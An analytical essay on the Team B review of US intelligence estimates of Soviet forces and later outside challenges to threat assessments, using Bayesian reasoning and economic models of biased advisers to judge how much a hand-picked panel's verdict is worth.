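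### Missile accuracy

The most consequential numbers came from the separate panel on missile accuracy. When the Soviets began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1974, the American agencies put their circular error probable, the radius within which half the warheads land, at about 470 metres. They thought a further generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 metres. By these estimates, the Soviets could not threaten most American missiles in their silos before the mid to late 1980s. The panel argued that Soviet guidance was better, and after 1976 official estimates generally assumed about 400 metres.

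According to the documents Podvig examined, the three new missiles were accurate to 700 metres (the SS-17 and SS-18) and 650 metres (the SS-19). The agencies had overestimated Soviet accuracy even before Team B began work, and the later revision moved the estimate further from the truth. Both teams overestimated accuracy, so the true figures lay outside the range between their positions.

By the inverse-square rule, assuming a circular error probable (CEP) of 400 metres instead of 700 made each warhead look about three times as effective against a hardened silo as it was. If misses scatter evenly around the target, the chance that a warhead lands within a distance R is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). Suppose that every warhead works and destroys a silo whenever it lands within 400 metres of it. With a CEP of 400 metres, one warhead succeeds 50 per cent of the time and a pair 75 per cent. With a CEP of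 700 metres, one warhead succeeds only about 20 per cent of the time and a pair about 36 per cent.

A larger error followed in October 1977, when the Soviets began testing improved versions of the same missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for a generation they had not expected until several years later, and estimated their circular error probable at 220 to 280 metres. According to Soviet figures, it was 350 to 430 metres. The Soviets did not decide to develop missiles accurate to 220 metres until 1983, and deployed them in 1988.

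These estimates produced the fear of a "window of vulnerability", a period in the early and mid-1980s when the Soviets would supposedly be able to destroy America's land-based missiles before the United States could field new ones. A 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 at most about 17 of 1,000 American silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. In 1981 the agencies reported that such an attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos. Podvig recalculated the threat with the Soviet figures and found that the Soviets barely reached that capability in 1991. His model is simple, but it matches the official results with the official assumptions, so the difference comes from the missile data.

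Podvig's figures have limits. Soviet engineers recorded a "maximum error" instead of the American measure, and he divided it by 2.3 to convert it. The improved missiles flew about 6,300 kilometres in their tests, while a real attack on American silos would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Errors normally grow with distance, so the missiles would probably have been even less accurate in an attack than he calculated. His figures also have some American support, since in 1985 the intelligence agencies raised their estimate of the improved SS-19's error from about 220 metres to about 390, which is within the range in the Soviet papers.

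It is harder to say how much of the error Team B caused. Podvig says the panel's challenge began the revision to 400 metres, though he adds that this step was small on its own. Garthoff maintains that where later estimates appeared to follow the panel, new evidence caused the change. Either way, the agencies themselves made the larger mistake about the improved missiles, a year after the panel disbanded.

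The Americans also overestimated how well Soviet missiles would survive an attack. Independent researchers, working from a NATO list of targets, found that planners had rated Soviet silos to withstand blast pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch, and some as high as 25,000. The strongest Soviet silos were built for 1,500, and in 1979 only about a quarter of silos met that standard. About 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. Podvig estimates that about 300 Soviet intercontinental missiles would have been available for retaliation after an American first strike in 1979, about 40 per cent fewer than American intelligence believed.

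### The defence budget and the threat of 1980 to 1983

Team B's strongest criticism was of the agencies' estimates of Soviet military spending. Until 1975 the agencies had put this spending at 6 to 8 per cent of national output, about the same share as in the United States or lower. Then a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970 reported a total twice the American estimate for that year. The agencies accepted the correction, which implied that their estimates had been wrong by this much for a decade or more. The panel argued that the low figures had reassured senior readers that the military balance could never become badly skewed. It also complained that analysts who proposed higher figures had met strong resistance.

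The panel also noticed that in 1967, when Washington was debating its own missile defences, the estimators wrote that cost would force the Soviets to make hard choices about theirs. The estimators toned down this argument in 1968 and had dropped it by 1971, without citing any new evidence about the Soviet economy. After the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, they did not consider whether the Soviets would spend the savings on other weapons. The panel saw a strong, though only circumstantial, case that American policy had influenced the analysis. It was right to raise the question, which did not depend on any belief about Soviet aims.

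The panel then overreached by arguing that competition from the civilian economy had not constrained Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. According to Garthoff, analysts later learned that Soviet leaders had just cut the rate of military spending when the panel made this argument, and did not raise it again for nine years. The panel had expected a continuing build-up, though the needs of the civilian economy may not have caused the cut. Higher spending could also count against the panel's argument. If the Soviets were paying more for the same forces, as Rumsfeld had told Ford, the burden on their economy was heavier than the agencies had thought.

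The panel's most specific warning was of a threat that might peak between 1980 and 1983, but the panel did not say exactly what would happen. Elsewhere it wrote that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough superiority to mount "direct military challenges to Western vital interests". No such challenge took place. The Soviets assembled forces around Poland, a country in their own bloc, in late 1980 and again in late 1981, but did not send them in. A defender of the panel could point to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, since the panel had warned that Moscow was becoming more willing to take risks and had cited its support for one side in Angola's civil war. But the estimators also wrote, in March 1980, that the Soviets might feel freer to act in places that mattered less to Washington, such as Afghanistan.

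The strategic balance did not peak in Moscow's favour either. In 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads ready for use and the Soviets about 6,000. The Soviets added 1,050 missile launchers and bombers between 1968 and 1972, and the Americans had added 1,060 in the five years before that, yet the panel called the Soviet effort "without parallel" in the twentieth century except for Nazi rearmament. Its report largely left out American forces, which made this comparison easy to miss. Ten years after the panel wrote, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament. Garthoff thinks that 1976 called for a more imaginative "Team C", and neither side had seriously considered that the Soviet Union might grow weaker.

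### Did Soviet leaders expect to win a nuclear war?

The official estimate of December 1976 was closer to Team B on this question than the public quarrel suggested. Its main text said that the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better placed than the United States if war came, but not whether they thought this realistic. State Department analysts dissented, doubting that Soviet leaders regarded a war-winning posture as a practical goal. The military intelligence services dissented in the opposite direction and came close to Team B's view. They believed that Soviet leaders thought they could fight a nuclear war and keep enough in reserve to dominate the world afterwards.

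The best direct evidence comes from interviews that the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, conducted with former Soviet officers, analysts and weapons officials around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the resulting 1995 study with a summary in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. According to the interviews, a 1968 Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first, and nobody in the leadership believed the official ideology that the country could survive one. Brezhnev heard an estimate of 80 million dead at a 1972 exercise, where he was asked to press a launch button. One general recalled that Brezhnev trembled and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

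The same interviews support part of what Team B said. The Soviets did want superiority, especially in the number of land-based missiles. They planned for fighting a nuclear war and did not rule out striking first if they saw the United States preparing to attack, an option Brezhnev gave up only in 1980. The BDM researchers concluded that American officials had come to underrate the danger of such a pre-emptive strike, a mistake that could have led them to take a fatal risk in a crisis. Analysts who found the official estimates too reassuring were therefore right to worry about this danger.

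Team B was wrong about the reason for Soviet behaviour. Almost all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Soviet officers studied satellite photographs of American missile fields, saw that the silos were lightly protected and close together, and concluded that the Americans must intend to fire those missiles first. Team B had considered fear as an explanation and largely rejected it, writing that insecurity played a far smaller part in Soviet thinking than Americans supposed and that the Russian outlook was traditionally confident and aggressive. If the interviewees were telling the truth, the Soviets were making the same inference about American missiles that Team B was making about Soviet ones.

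The interviews offer another explanation for the size of the build-up. Former officials said that the missile industry had enough influence to deliver weapons the armed forces had not requested, and that design bureaus competed to build missiles for the same task. If factories and design bureaus drove production, the number of missiles is weak evidence of what the leaders meant to do with them. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not persuaded by this part.

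The interviews are imperfect evidence because the officials were recalling events from as much as 25 years earlier, and men who had spent their careers preparing for nuclear war had an interest in presenting those preparations as defensive. They also contradicted one another. Some said the Soviets had deployed a system to launch missiles automatically after an attack, while one senior general said the Soviets had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous. Marshall recorded that the study's director had left before finishing it, and that he himself was not entirely satisfied with the result.

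Podvig looked for documents to test what the officials had said, and found that the Soviets had concentrated on being able to strike back. Every new missile programme included work to keep the missile usable after a nuclear attack, and the missiles of the 1970s could be launched within about three minutes of a strike on their silos. The Soviets also spent heavily on mobile missiles and on radars and satellites to detect an attack. In 1980 they shelved a guided warhead that would have made their missiles much more accurate, which a government seeking to destroy American silos would have been unlikely to do. Podvig concedes that investment in accuracy and multiple warheads might, taken alone, point to a first strike, but he bases his conclusion on where the Soviets put most of their effort.

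Documents written at the time are better evidence than memories, but here they are not fully independent of the interviews. Podvig's main source is the papers of Kataev, who was also one of the officials BDM interviewed. The two sources agree, which is encouraging, but other archives could still change the conclusions.

### The estimators' longer record

Team B charged that the official estimates had consistently underrated the Soviet threat. The charge was correct for the 1960s, at least on intercontinental missiles. The table below uses Garthoff's figures, which count operational launchers.

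| Date of estimate | Forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In the late 1950s, the estimators had little hard information and preferred to assume the worst. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had built almost none of the forecast missiles. For the rest of the decade, the estimators forecast too few. They reasoned that a few hundred protected missiles would deter an attack, so the Soviets would not need to match the American force. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter and was building more than 1,000. The Air Force usually gave the highest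 figures, but its 1964 dissent was also too low, forecasting only 600 to 900 missiles by 1970.

By 1970 the estimators had stopped committing themselves and offered a range of 1,350 to 2,100 launchers, which included the eventual number but was too wide to be of much use. After the 1972 arms agreement fixed the number of launchers, the argument moved to missile accuracy and warheads, and the estimates again became too high. Podvig takes the estimates' figures for warheads on land-based missiles from *Intelligence Forecasts of Soviet Intercontinental Attack Forces*, the CIA's April 1989 review of its own forecasts. The 1974 estimate projected a low of about 7,000 and a high of 14,000 by the mid-1980s, and those of 1975 to 1979 ranged from 6,500 to 9,000. In 1981 and 1982 the agencies expected about 10,000 by 1988 if the Soviets ignored the limits in SALT II. The Soviets planned to reach 6,200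 to 6,500 in the early 1980s and stay there.

The direction of error thus changed twice in about fifteen years. Team B's annex on the history of the estimates covered 1962 to 1975, so it began just after the largest overestimates had ended. By 1976 the agencies were already overestimating the accuracy of Soviet missiles, but a reader of the annex would have seen a long run of underestimates and might reasonably have expected another.

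### What the panel's defenders can still claim

Richard Pipes based his 1986 defence of Team B mainly on his reading of Soviet doctrine and on Washington's later change to its own doctrine, rather than on the panel's weapons forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy, in its 2025 reprint, likewise defended the panel's account of what was wrong with American assessments. Neither defence depends on the number of Backfire bombers. The panel had good grounds to criticise the missile forecasts of the 1960s, the budget figures and the neglect of Soviet theatre forces.

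Washington's change of doctrine shows that the panel's argument had influence, but not that it was true. Preparing to prevail in a nuclear war would have looked just as necessary to officials in 1982 whether or not they had read the Soviets correctly.

Pipes's claim about Soviet doctrine has more substance. Soviet strategists did write that victory was possible, and the armed forces planned accordingly. The panel argued for taking such statements literally because Communist rulers could not tell their own officials things that differed much from what they meant without disorienting the people who had to carry out their orders. It thought American politicians, by contrast, could make empty speeches.

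According to the interview evidence, Soviet doctrine held for years that the country could win a nuclear war, while the General Staff had studies showing that it could not, and officers kept preparing for the war regardless. Team B's advice to read Soviet journals and speeches was sound, since counting missiles could not reveal what Soviet leaders believed, but the journals did not reveal it either. The 1968 study was secret, and a careful reader of the published doctrine could not have known that the men who approved the doctrine did not believe it.

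## When is the verdict of a hand-picked panel evidence?

Readers of the Team B report had to decide in the winter of 1976 how much of it to believe, eight years before they could check it by counting Backfire bombers. They could take into account that the organisers had deliberately chosen people with a sombre view of the Soviet threat. The Senate committee thought this had settled the outcome in advance, but Senator Moynihan defended the choice.

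### Moynihan's defence

Moynihan argued, in a separate statement attached to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 1978 report, that it was reasonable to recruit people who had disagreed with the estimates, since the panel's job was to explain past errors. A similar experiment in 1962, he wrote, might have called for a panel of analysts who had been sceptical of the "missile gap", the belief that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, John F. Kennedy took up the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for President.

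Moynihan also thought that outsiders force committees to face the weak points in arguments they have become comfortable with. He expected people who dislike a panel's findings to call it biased whoever sits on it, especially if it criticises them.

The 1962 example helps him less than it seems to. By then satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap, so everyone knew that the estimates had been wrong and in which direction, and a panel of sceptics would have been explaining a known error. In 1976 the missile forecasts of the 1960s and the figures for Soviet military spending were also known to have been too low, but nobody had shown that the estimators were wrong about Soviet objectives.

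The sceptics of 1962 might also have been wrong about later forecasts. From 1963 the estimators forecast too few Soviet missiles, and a panel chosen because its members had thought the old forecasts too high would probably have pushed the new ones even lower.

### What an alarm is worth

A reader can use the likelihood ratio to work out how far such a panel's verdict should change their mind. The ratio is the probability of a particular report if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same report if the claim is false. The reader multiplies their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio to get the updated odds. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured such figures for Team B.

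Suppose a reader thinks it 50 per cent likely that a threat is worse than the official estimate. A one-sided panel, chosen because its members are already alarmed, reports "worse than thought" 95 per cent of the time if the threat is worse and 85 per cent of the time if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, so the report should raise the reader's probability only to about 53 per cent. An even-handed panel that is right 80 per cent of the time in either case has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the same report from that panel should raise the probability to 80 per cent.

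The example now adds an opposed panel of doves, who report "worse than thought" 15 per cent of the time if that is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. The table assumes that the panels reach their conclusions independently.

| Report | Chance if the threat is worse | Chance if it is not | Reader moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided panel: worse | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| One-sided panel: not worse | 5% | 15% | 25% |
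| Even-handed panel: worse | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| One-sided and opposed panels: both worse | 14.25% | 4.25% | 77% |
| One-sided panel: worse; opposed panel: not worse | 80.75% | 80.75% | 50% |

A one-sided panel's report is informative when it goes against the panel's leaning, but much less so when it agrees. If a hawkish panel and a dovish panel are both alarmed, nearly all the change in the reader's belief comes from the doves, whose alarm alone would have taken him to 75 per cent. Ten independent hawkish panels would all have to be alarmed to move him that far. Usually, though, each panel would report what its organisers expected. This happens about 81 per cent of the time whether or not the threat is worse, so the reader should then stay where he started.

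In February 1977 the CIA's staff admitted that the estimators had engaged in mirror-imaging. That admission was a surprise of this kind, so it was better evidence for the charge than the panel's assertion.

Senator Wallop asked whether the committee, by calling the outcome "predetermined", meant that the panel's analyses were "academically dishonest". The calculation does not require dishonesty. The organisers chose Pipes and his colleagues for a view they already held, so the panel could sincerely have reached the same verdict about a more modest Soviet Union. If an outcome is literally predetermined, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the verdict should not change anyone's beliefs.

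Readers also need to know about the bias to allow for it. Chung and Harbaugh ran an experiment in which an expert recommends one of two options and gains if the other person takes either. When people knew the expert favoured one option, they partly discounted a recommendation for it. A newspaper reader in December 1976 who took Team B for an even-handed panel would have had no reason to discount its verdict, and on the numbers above would have moved to 80 per cent instead of 53.

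### When a biased adviser is useful

The comparison with the even-handed panel is a little unfair, because that panel is also better informed. The one-sided panel is right 95 per cent of the time when the threat is worse and 15 per cent of the time when it is not, an average of 55 per cent. An even-handed panel that was right only 55 per cent of the time could be less useful than the one-sided panel.

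In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a decision-maker who simply wants the best result and has fallible advisers. He showed that under some reasonable conditions this person should practise selective exposure, which means preferring sources that lean towards his existing view. The result did not depend on biased advice being easier to obtain or more pleasant to hear. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the dangers of a policy when a neutral adviser's recommendation would not.

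Using the same illustrative numbers, suppose a President thinks it 70 per cent likely that the threat is worse and will cancel a new weapon only if that figure drops below 50. If the hawkish panel reports that the threat is no worse, he should drop to 44 per cent and cancel. The same report would take him only to 68 per cent if it came from the doves, or 66 if it came from the 55-per-cent even-handed panel, so he would go ahead with the weapon. For a President who starts at 30 per cent, the dovish panel is the useful one, because its report that the threat is worse would take him to 56 per cent, while the same report from the hawks would take him only to 32.

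This is a problem for Moynihan. The Board most needed to convince readers who found the official estimates plausible, and a verdict from hawks should hardly have moved them. Team B's verdict was most useful to people who already agreed with the panel, and then only if it went against their views.

*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) gives more support to the contrarian, an adviser whose bias runs against what the decision-maker would otherwise do. It compares him with a conformist. If advisers can acquire only coarse information, the contrarian acquires more of it on average and is the better choice. If advisers are fully informed, or can get fine detail with little effort, the better choice depends on what the decision-maker believes beforehand. In the symmetrical cases studied, the contrarian is better when the truth probably lies towards one of two extremes,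 and the conformist is better when it probably lies near the middle. The evidence on Soviet intentions in 1976 was coarse, but the contrarian's advantage in such cases comes from gathering more information, so it lies in what he finds.

### Two experts and two advocates

Psychologists have tested appointed dissenters in the laboratory, but the results here on consulting several advisers are deductions that depend on their assumptions. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), two experts know the truth exactly, have their own preferences about the decision, and can claim anything without penalty. The decision-maker gains from consulting both only if they lean in opposite directions, and then he always does. Even then the experts do not reveal everything, though they may if he lets them rebut each other.

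Pipes thought of sending his draft to Wohlstetter, Teller and Foster, who shared his views. On these assumptions, a reader would have learned nothing from their opinions. Real experts do not know the whole truth, so a friendly reviewer may still catch a factual mistake, but his approval adds little evidence.

In Krishna and Morgan's model, the experts already have their information. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) asks who will gather it, and makes the strongest theoretical case for deliberately one-sided teams. In the model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank 2003), a decision-maker chooses between two opposed policies and the status quo. Evidence for one policy shifts the decision towards it, but evidence for both cancels out. Searching takes effort, and researchers cannot forge or conceal evidence. The decision-maker can reward them only according to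 the decision, because decisions are easier to verify than information.

Suppose a researcher is rewarded when his findings shift a decision, and a search for evidence on either side succeeds 60 per cent of the time. If he searches one side, he has a 60 per cent chance of reward. If he also searches the other, his chance falls to 48 per cent (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because his findings often cancel. He therefore stops after one search. Two advocates, each rewarded when the decision goes his way, will search both sides between them. Nobody pays intelligence analysts in quite this way, but an analyst whose two discoveries cancel also leaves the estimate unchanged and may appear to have achieved nothing.

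Beniers and colleagues extended the model to two periods. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other has no reason to continue unless he also gets a reward for preserving the status quo. Letting the advocates work in turn lowers the cost of the rewards, but either the decision takes longer or they collect less evidence.

The 1976 exercise had an advocate for only one side, because nobody had the job of arguing that Soviet aims were more modest than the estimate held. Wallop defended the exercise, but his own proposal was closer to the theory. He wanted separate, competing teams, each making the best case the evidence allowed.

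Economists disagree about whether even two opposed advocates do better than a neutral investigator. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* presents a model in which an arbitrator does strictly better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. In Kim's model of civil litigation, parties who gather the evidence themselves can behave in ways that leave the court more uncertain and its decisions less accurate than under a centralised procedure.

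### Where the models fit badly

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each advocate searches for his own evidence. Team B instead worked from the same data as the government's analysts, which isolates differences of interpretation but gives up independence. In *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2024), Park and Squintani describe a leader who chooses between a closely aligned adviser, whose information is imprecise or overlaps with the leader's own, and a more biased one, whose information is independent or more precise. Team B had the second adviser's bias, but its secret evidence was not independent of the government's. Pipes did, however, bring a historian's knowledge of Russia.

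Opposed panels can make the same mistake when they work from the same evidence. In the illustration, alarm from both panels left the reader 77 per cent sure that the threat was worse than thought. Suppose that, when the threat is no worse than thought, there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared file contains something misleading enough to alarm both panels. The reader should then be only about 51 per cent sure. Something similar happened with missile accuracy, which the agencies and the Team B panel both overestimated. A better balance of hawks and doves would probably not have exposed that error.

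Most of these models also assume a decision-maker who can see the evidence, or at least notice that somebody is withholding it. Beniers and colleagues summarise a 1986 result by the economists Milgrom and Roberts, which is that a sophisticated reader draws conclusions from what an interested party leaves out, while an unsophisticated reader learns only what he is told and is better off if parties with conflicting interests report to him. In 1976 the public had leaks from a classified report and no opposing report to compare them with.

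The Board was not neutral either, since it already thought the estimates were deficient when it helped choose the experts. *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), a formal study of how policymakers get their information, concludes that a sufficiently biased policymaker will receive information that shares his bias. The Board was only one of Team B's readers, but its satisfaction with the report was not evidence that the report was right.

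### What remains of the argument

Moynihan did not rely wholly on the panel's authority. He proposed an "objective standard", which was how well a line of argument had predicted and explained recent events. This is a good test however the organisers choose a panel, because a biased forecaster who is repeatedly right has earned some trust. But Moynihan applied it mainly to the estimators, who in his view had largely failed it for a dozen years. He wrote that the panel offered "the possibility of greater predictive success", but that success was still unproven in February 1978, since the estimators' past failures did not make their critics' forecasts accurate.

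His defence works much better for the panel's arguments and facts, because a reader can check those without trusting the panel. Anyone with access to the old estimates could confirm, for instance, that the argument about the cost of Soviet missile defence had disappeared from them. It took people who distrusted the estimates to go back and look, as one would expect from Dewatripont and Tirole's theory.

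Checking each item a panel cites is not quite enough, because a panel can choose true facts that mislead when put together. Team B did this when it largely left out American forces. An opposed team with the same access and the same twelve weeks would have had good reason to include them. Moynihan's imaginary sceptics of 1962 would have needed the same scrutiny. The satellite photographs would have supported their case against the missile gap, and the sceptics' agreement with one another would have added almost nothing to it.

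## What happened when later threat estimates were challenged?

In the 1990s Congress arranged two outside reviews, less than two years apart, of how soon a hostile country other than Russia or China could hit the United States with a long-range missile. The two groups gave different answers. Both had access to the intelligence agencies' work, and enough time has passed to check their answers. Later challenges concerned Iraq's links with al-Qaeda, whether Osama bin Laden was living in a walled house in Pakistan, and the intentions of Hamas.

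### The missile threat to the United States

In November 1995 the American intelligence agencies judged, in NIE 95-19, that over the next fifteen years no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Republicans in Congress who wanted a national missile defence did not welcome this judgement. On 28 February 1996 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council defended the estimate before the House National Security Committee. The same day the committee's chairman, Floyd Spence, asked GAO, Congress's audit office, to examine it. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) reported that the estimators had worded their main judgement as if it were 100 per cent certain, which their own caveats and gaps in evidence did not justify.

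Some members of Congress went further and alleged that policymakers had influenced the analysts. Congress ordered a review by independent outsiders, and the Director of Central Intelligence, John Deutch, asked one of his predecessors, Robert Gates, to lead it. The panel's other six members included the physicist Sidney Drell and Jasper Welch, the Air Force general who had advised Team B's panel on Soviet objectives. Their report, released as CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), rejected the allegation and called such unsupported attacks on analysts "irresponsible". The panel thought the estimate "politically naive", because senior managers had not warned the analysts how politicians would use it.

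The Gates panel found that the agencies had a stronger case than the one they published. China had needed more than 20 years to develop its CSS-3 intercontinental missile. No country had ever built a multi-stage, long-range missile without flight-testing it, nearly always for several years. The estimators had this kind of evidence in their files but left much of it out. The panel concluded that a home-grown intercontinental missile from the Third World was unlikely to threaten the United States before 2010, even with foreign help.

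The panel was less satisfied with the reasoning about motives. The estimators had ignored motive when judging intercontinental missiles because they thought the technology was too far off for motive to matter. They agreed that a hostile country could already fire cruise missiles from a ship near the coast, but dismissed the danger because they could not see why anyone would choose that method. The panel also called it "foolish" to give so little attention to Alaska and Hawaii. It recommended a standing red team of inventive engineers to keep looking for ways a threat could arrive before 2010.

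Congress had meanwhile set up a larger inquiry. Leaders of both parties nominated its nine members, and Donald Rumsfeld, who had been Secretary of Defense during the Team B exercise, chaired it. The members included Paul Wolfowitz, another of Team B's advisers, but also Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-standing critic of missile defence. They had six months to "assess the nature and magnitude" of the missile threat, a mandate whose wording did not favour an alarming answer. They had broad access to secret material and to the agencies' experts.

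All nine members of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States agreed that the threat was growing faster than the agencies had reported. Their *Executive Summary* (1998) explains that they reached this view by changing the method. The agencies measured how far a missile programme had progressed from a known starting point. The commissioners asked what a country still had to do before its first long-range flight, and how it could do it, including through foreign help or buying complete missiles. They accepted that this meant extrapolating beyond the hard evidence, but wrote that when analysts had kept to what was known, their assessments had lagged behind the real programmes by two to eight years. North Korea, for instance, had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile after what seemed to be a single successful test, when the agencies had expected a regular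 series.

Garwin's signature gave readers more reason for concern than Wolfowitz's, because Garwin was a critic of missile defence and had less reason to look for a threat. But the commission's forecast was hard to prove wrong because, unlike the estimators' forecast, it had no fixed date. The commissioners wrote that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and that Americans might not know of the decision for several of those years. They applied this to Iran "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made". If Iran had no such missile in 2003, or in 2013, the commissioners could say that it had not yet decided.

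The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded at first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies* reprints part of a letter of 24 August 1998 in which their chairman wrote that the Chiefs were still confident of adequate warning. A week later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. It failed to put its satellite into orbit, but the third stage surprised American analysts, and the commission looked prescient. The Los Angeles Times' *Missile Threat to U.S. ‘Serious,’ Report Warns* reported that the next official estimate, in September 1999, followed Rumsfeld's lead. Its drafters projected that within fifteen years the United States would most likely face intercontinental missiles from North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. That year Congress made it national policy to deploy a missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

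Supporters thought the agencies had at last accepted the facts. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* argued that countries which copied proven designs did not need long test programmes, and pointed out that Pakistan had answered an Indian missile test in April 1999 with two of its own within days. But Greg Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, accused the commission in *Rumsfeld Reprise* of setting aside professional judgements in favour of "highly unlikely worst-case scenarios".

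The 1995 estimate and the Gates panel turned out to be right. In 2010 no new country had a missile that could reach the contiguous states. The commission had thought the Taepo Dong 2 could be ready to test within six months of an order. North Korea first flew it in 2006, and it failed in under a minute. By the end of 2015, when the 1999 estimate's period ended, North Korea had put a satellite into orbit, but neither it nor Iran nor Iraq had ever flown an intercontinental missile. The revision had moved the official view further from the truth, as the revision of Soviet missile accuracy had done after 1976.

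North Korea did not test intercontinental missiles until July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. By the end of November it had flown one with enough range to reach the whole American mainland. Testing had therefore taken five months, not the several years the Gates panel would have expected, which counts in the commission's favour. If Kim Jong Un made the decision soon after he came to power in December 2011, the commission's "about five years" was also nearly exact. But outsiders do not know when he made it, so they can neither credit the commission for that estimate nor blame it for the years that passed before the tests. American intelligence now holds that North Korea's missiles can reach American soil, though some of the foreign experts quoted in CBS News' *North Korea tests missile that it claims can target U.S. mainland* doubt that its warheads would survive re-entry.

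Iran still had no intercontinental missile in 2026. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in 2025 that Iran could develop a "militarily-viable" one by 2035 if it decided to, twice the time the commission had allowed in 1998. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because developing a missile fit for war takes longer than reaching a first flight. But both depend on Iran deciding to build the missile, and that condition is easily lost. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that Iran "could" field up to 60 such missiles by 2035, then wrote in the next sentence that it "will".

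In February 2026 President Trump told the country that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States. Sources told Hansler, Bertrand and colleagues (*Trump claimed Iran is building missiles that could soon hit the US*, 2026) that no intelligence supported this and that the assessments had not changed. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, would not comment on the agencies' view, but argued that Iran was increasing the range of its missiles and was clearly on a path towards one that could reach America. The United States was at war with Iran before the end of the month. In March the Director of National Intelligence repeated the 2035 estimate in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), and added that the agencies would revise it once they knew what the bombing had destroyed.

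### Iraq and al-Qaeda

Rumsfeld became Secretary of Defense again in 2001, with Wolfowitz as his deputy. After the attacks of 11 September, the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, assigned a few of its staff to reread the intelligence on terrorist networks and their links with governments. The department alone chose these people. By the summer of 2002 they were concentrating on Iraq's relations with al-Qaeda, which the CIA saw as scattered contacts between parties who distrusted each other. Feith's staff read the agencies' reports as signs of a mature, cooperative relationship.

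They briefed Rumsfeld in August, then George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, and in September senior aides to the President and the Vice President. The White House version included a slide, which Tenet had not seen, criticizing how the agencies assessed such information. The briefers also listed a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, the leader of the hijackers, as a known contact, though the agencies doubted that the meeting had taken place.

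The Pentagon's Inspector General reviewed the episode in 2007 and found nothing illegal or unauthorised, but judged it "inappropriate". The office had given decision-makers what were in effect intelligence assessments without making clear how far they departed from the agencies' agreed view. Feith replied that his staff had only criticised the agencies' work, as policy officials should, and that nobody had claimed to be presenting an official estimate. His point about the right to criticise was reasonable, and a Senate inquiry in 2004 had also held that analysts should expect hard and repeated questions. But the White House heard the criticism without the agencies' reply, so it had no easy way to judge it.

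The agencies were closer to the truth. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found no evidence of a "collaborative operational relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and none that Atta had been in Prague at the time. Researchers under contract to the Pentagon later reviewed about 600,000 captured Iraqi documents and found no direct operational link.

The agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons, and nobody organised a challenge to their estimate, which they wrote in under three weeks in October 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in July 2004 that the agencies had shared a presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes, and had read ambiguous evidence as confirmation. The committee said this presumption was so strong that they did not use their own established methods for questioning assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocates.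 The estimate did include dissents from State Department analysts, who did not think the evidence showed a revived nuclear programme, and from Energy Department experts, who doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium. Both were right, but their objections made little difference, as in 1969.

In 2002 officials pressed the agencies hard on a question the agencies had roughly right, but did not press them on the one they had wrong. Policymakers who wanted a stronger case against Iraq had a reason to challenge cautious judgements but not alarming ones.

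Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which created the post of Director of National Intelligence. The Act requires the Director to set up a process, run by a named person or body, to ensure that the agencies carry out alternative analysis, which the Act equates with red-team analysis. Other provisions require someone to monitor analytic standards and hear analysts' complaints of political pressure. But alternative analysis is required only "as appropriate", so the officials who produce an estimate have a large say in whether anyone tests it. If they shared a presumption as strong as the one in 2002, they could easily decide that no test was needed.

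### The compound in Abbottabad

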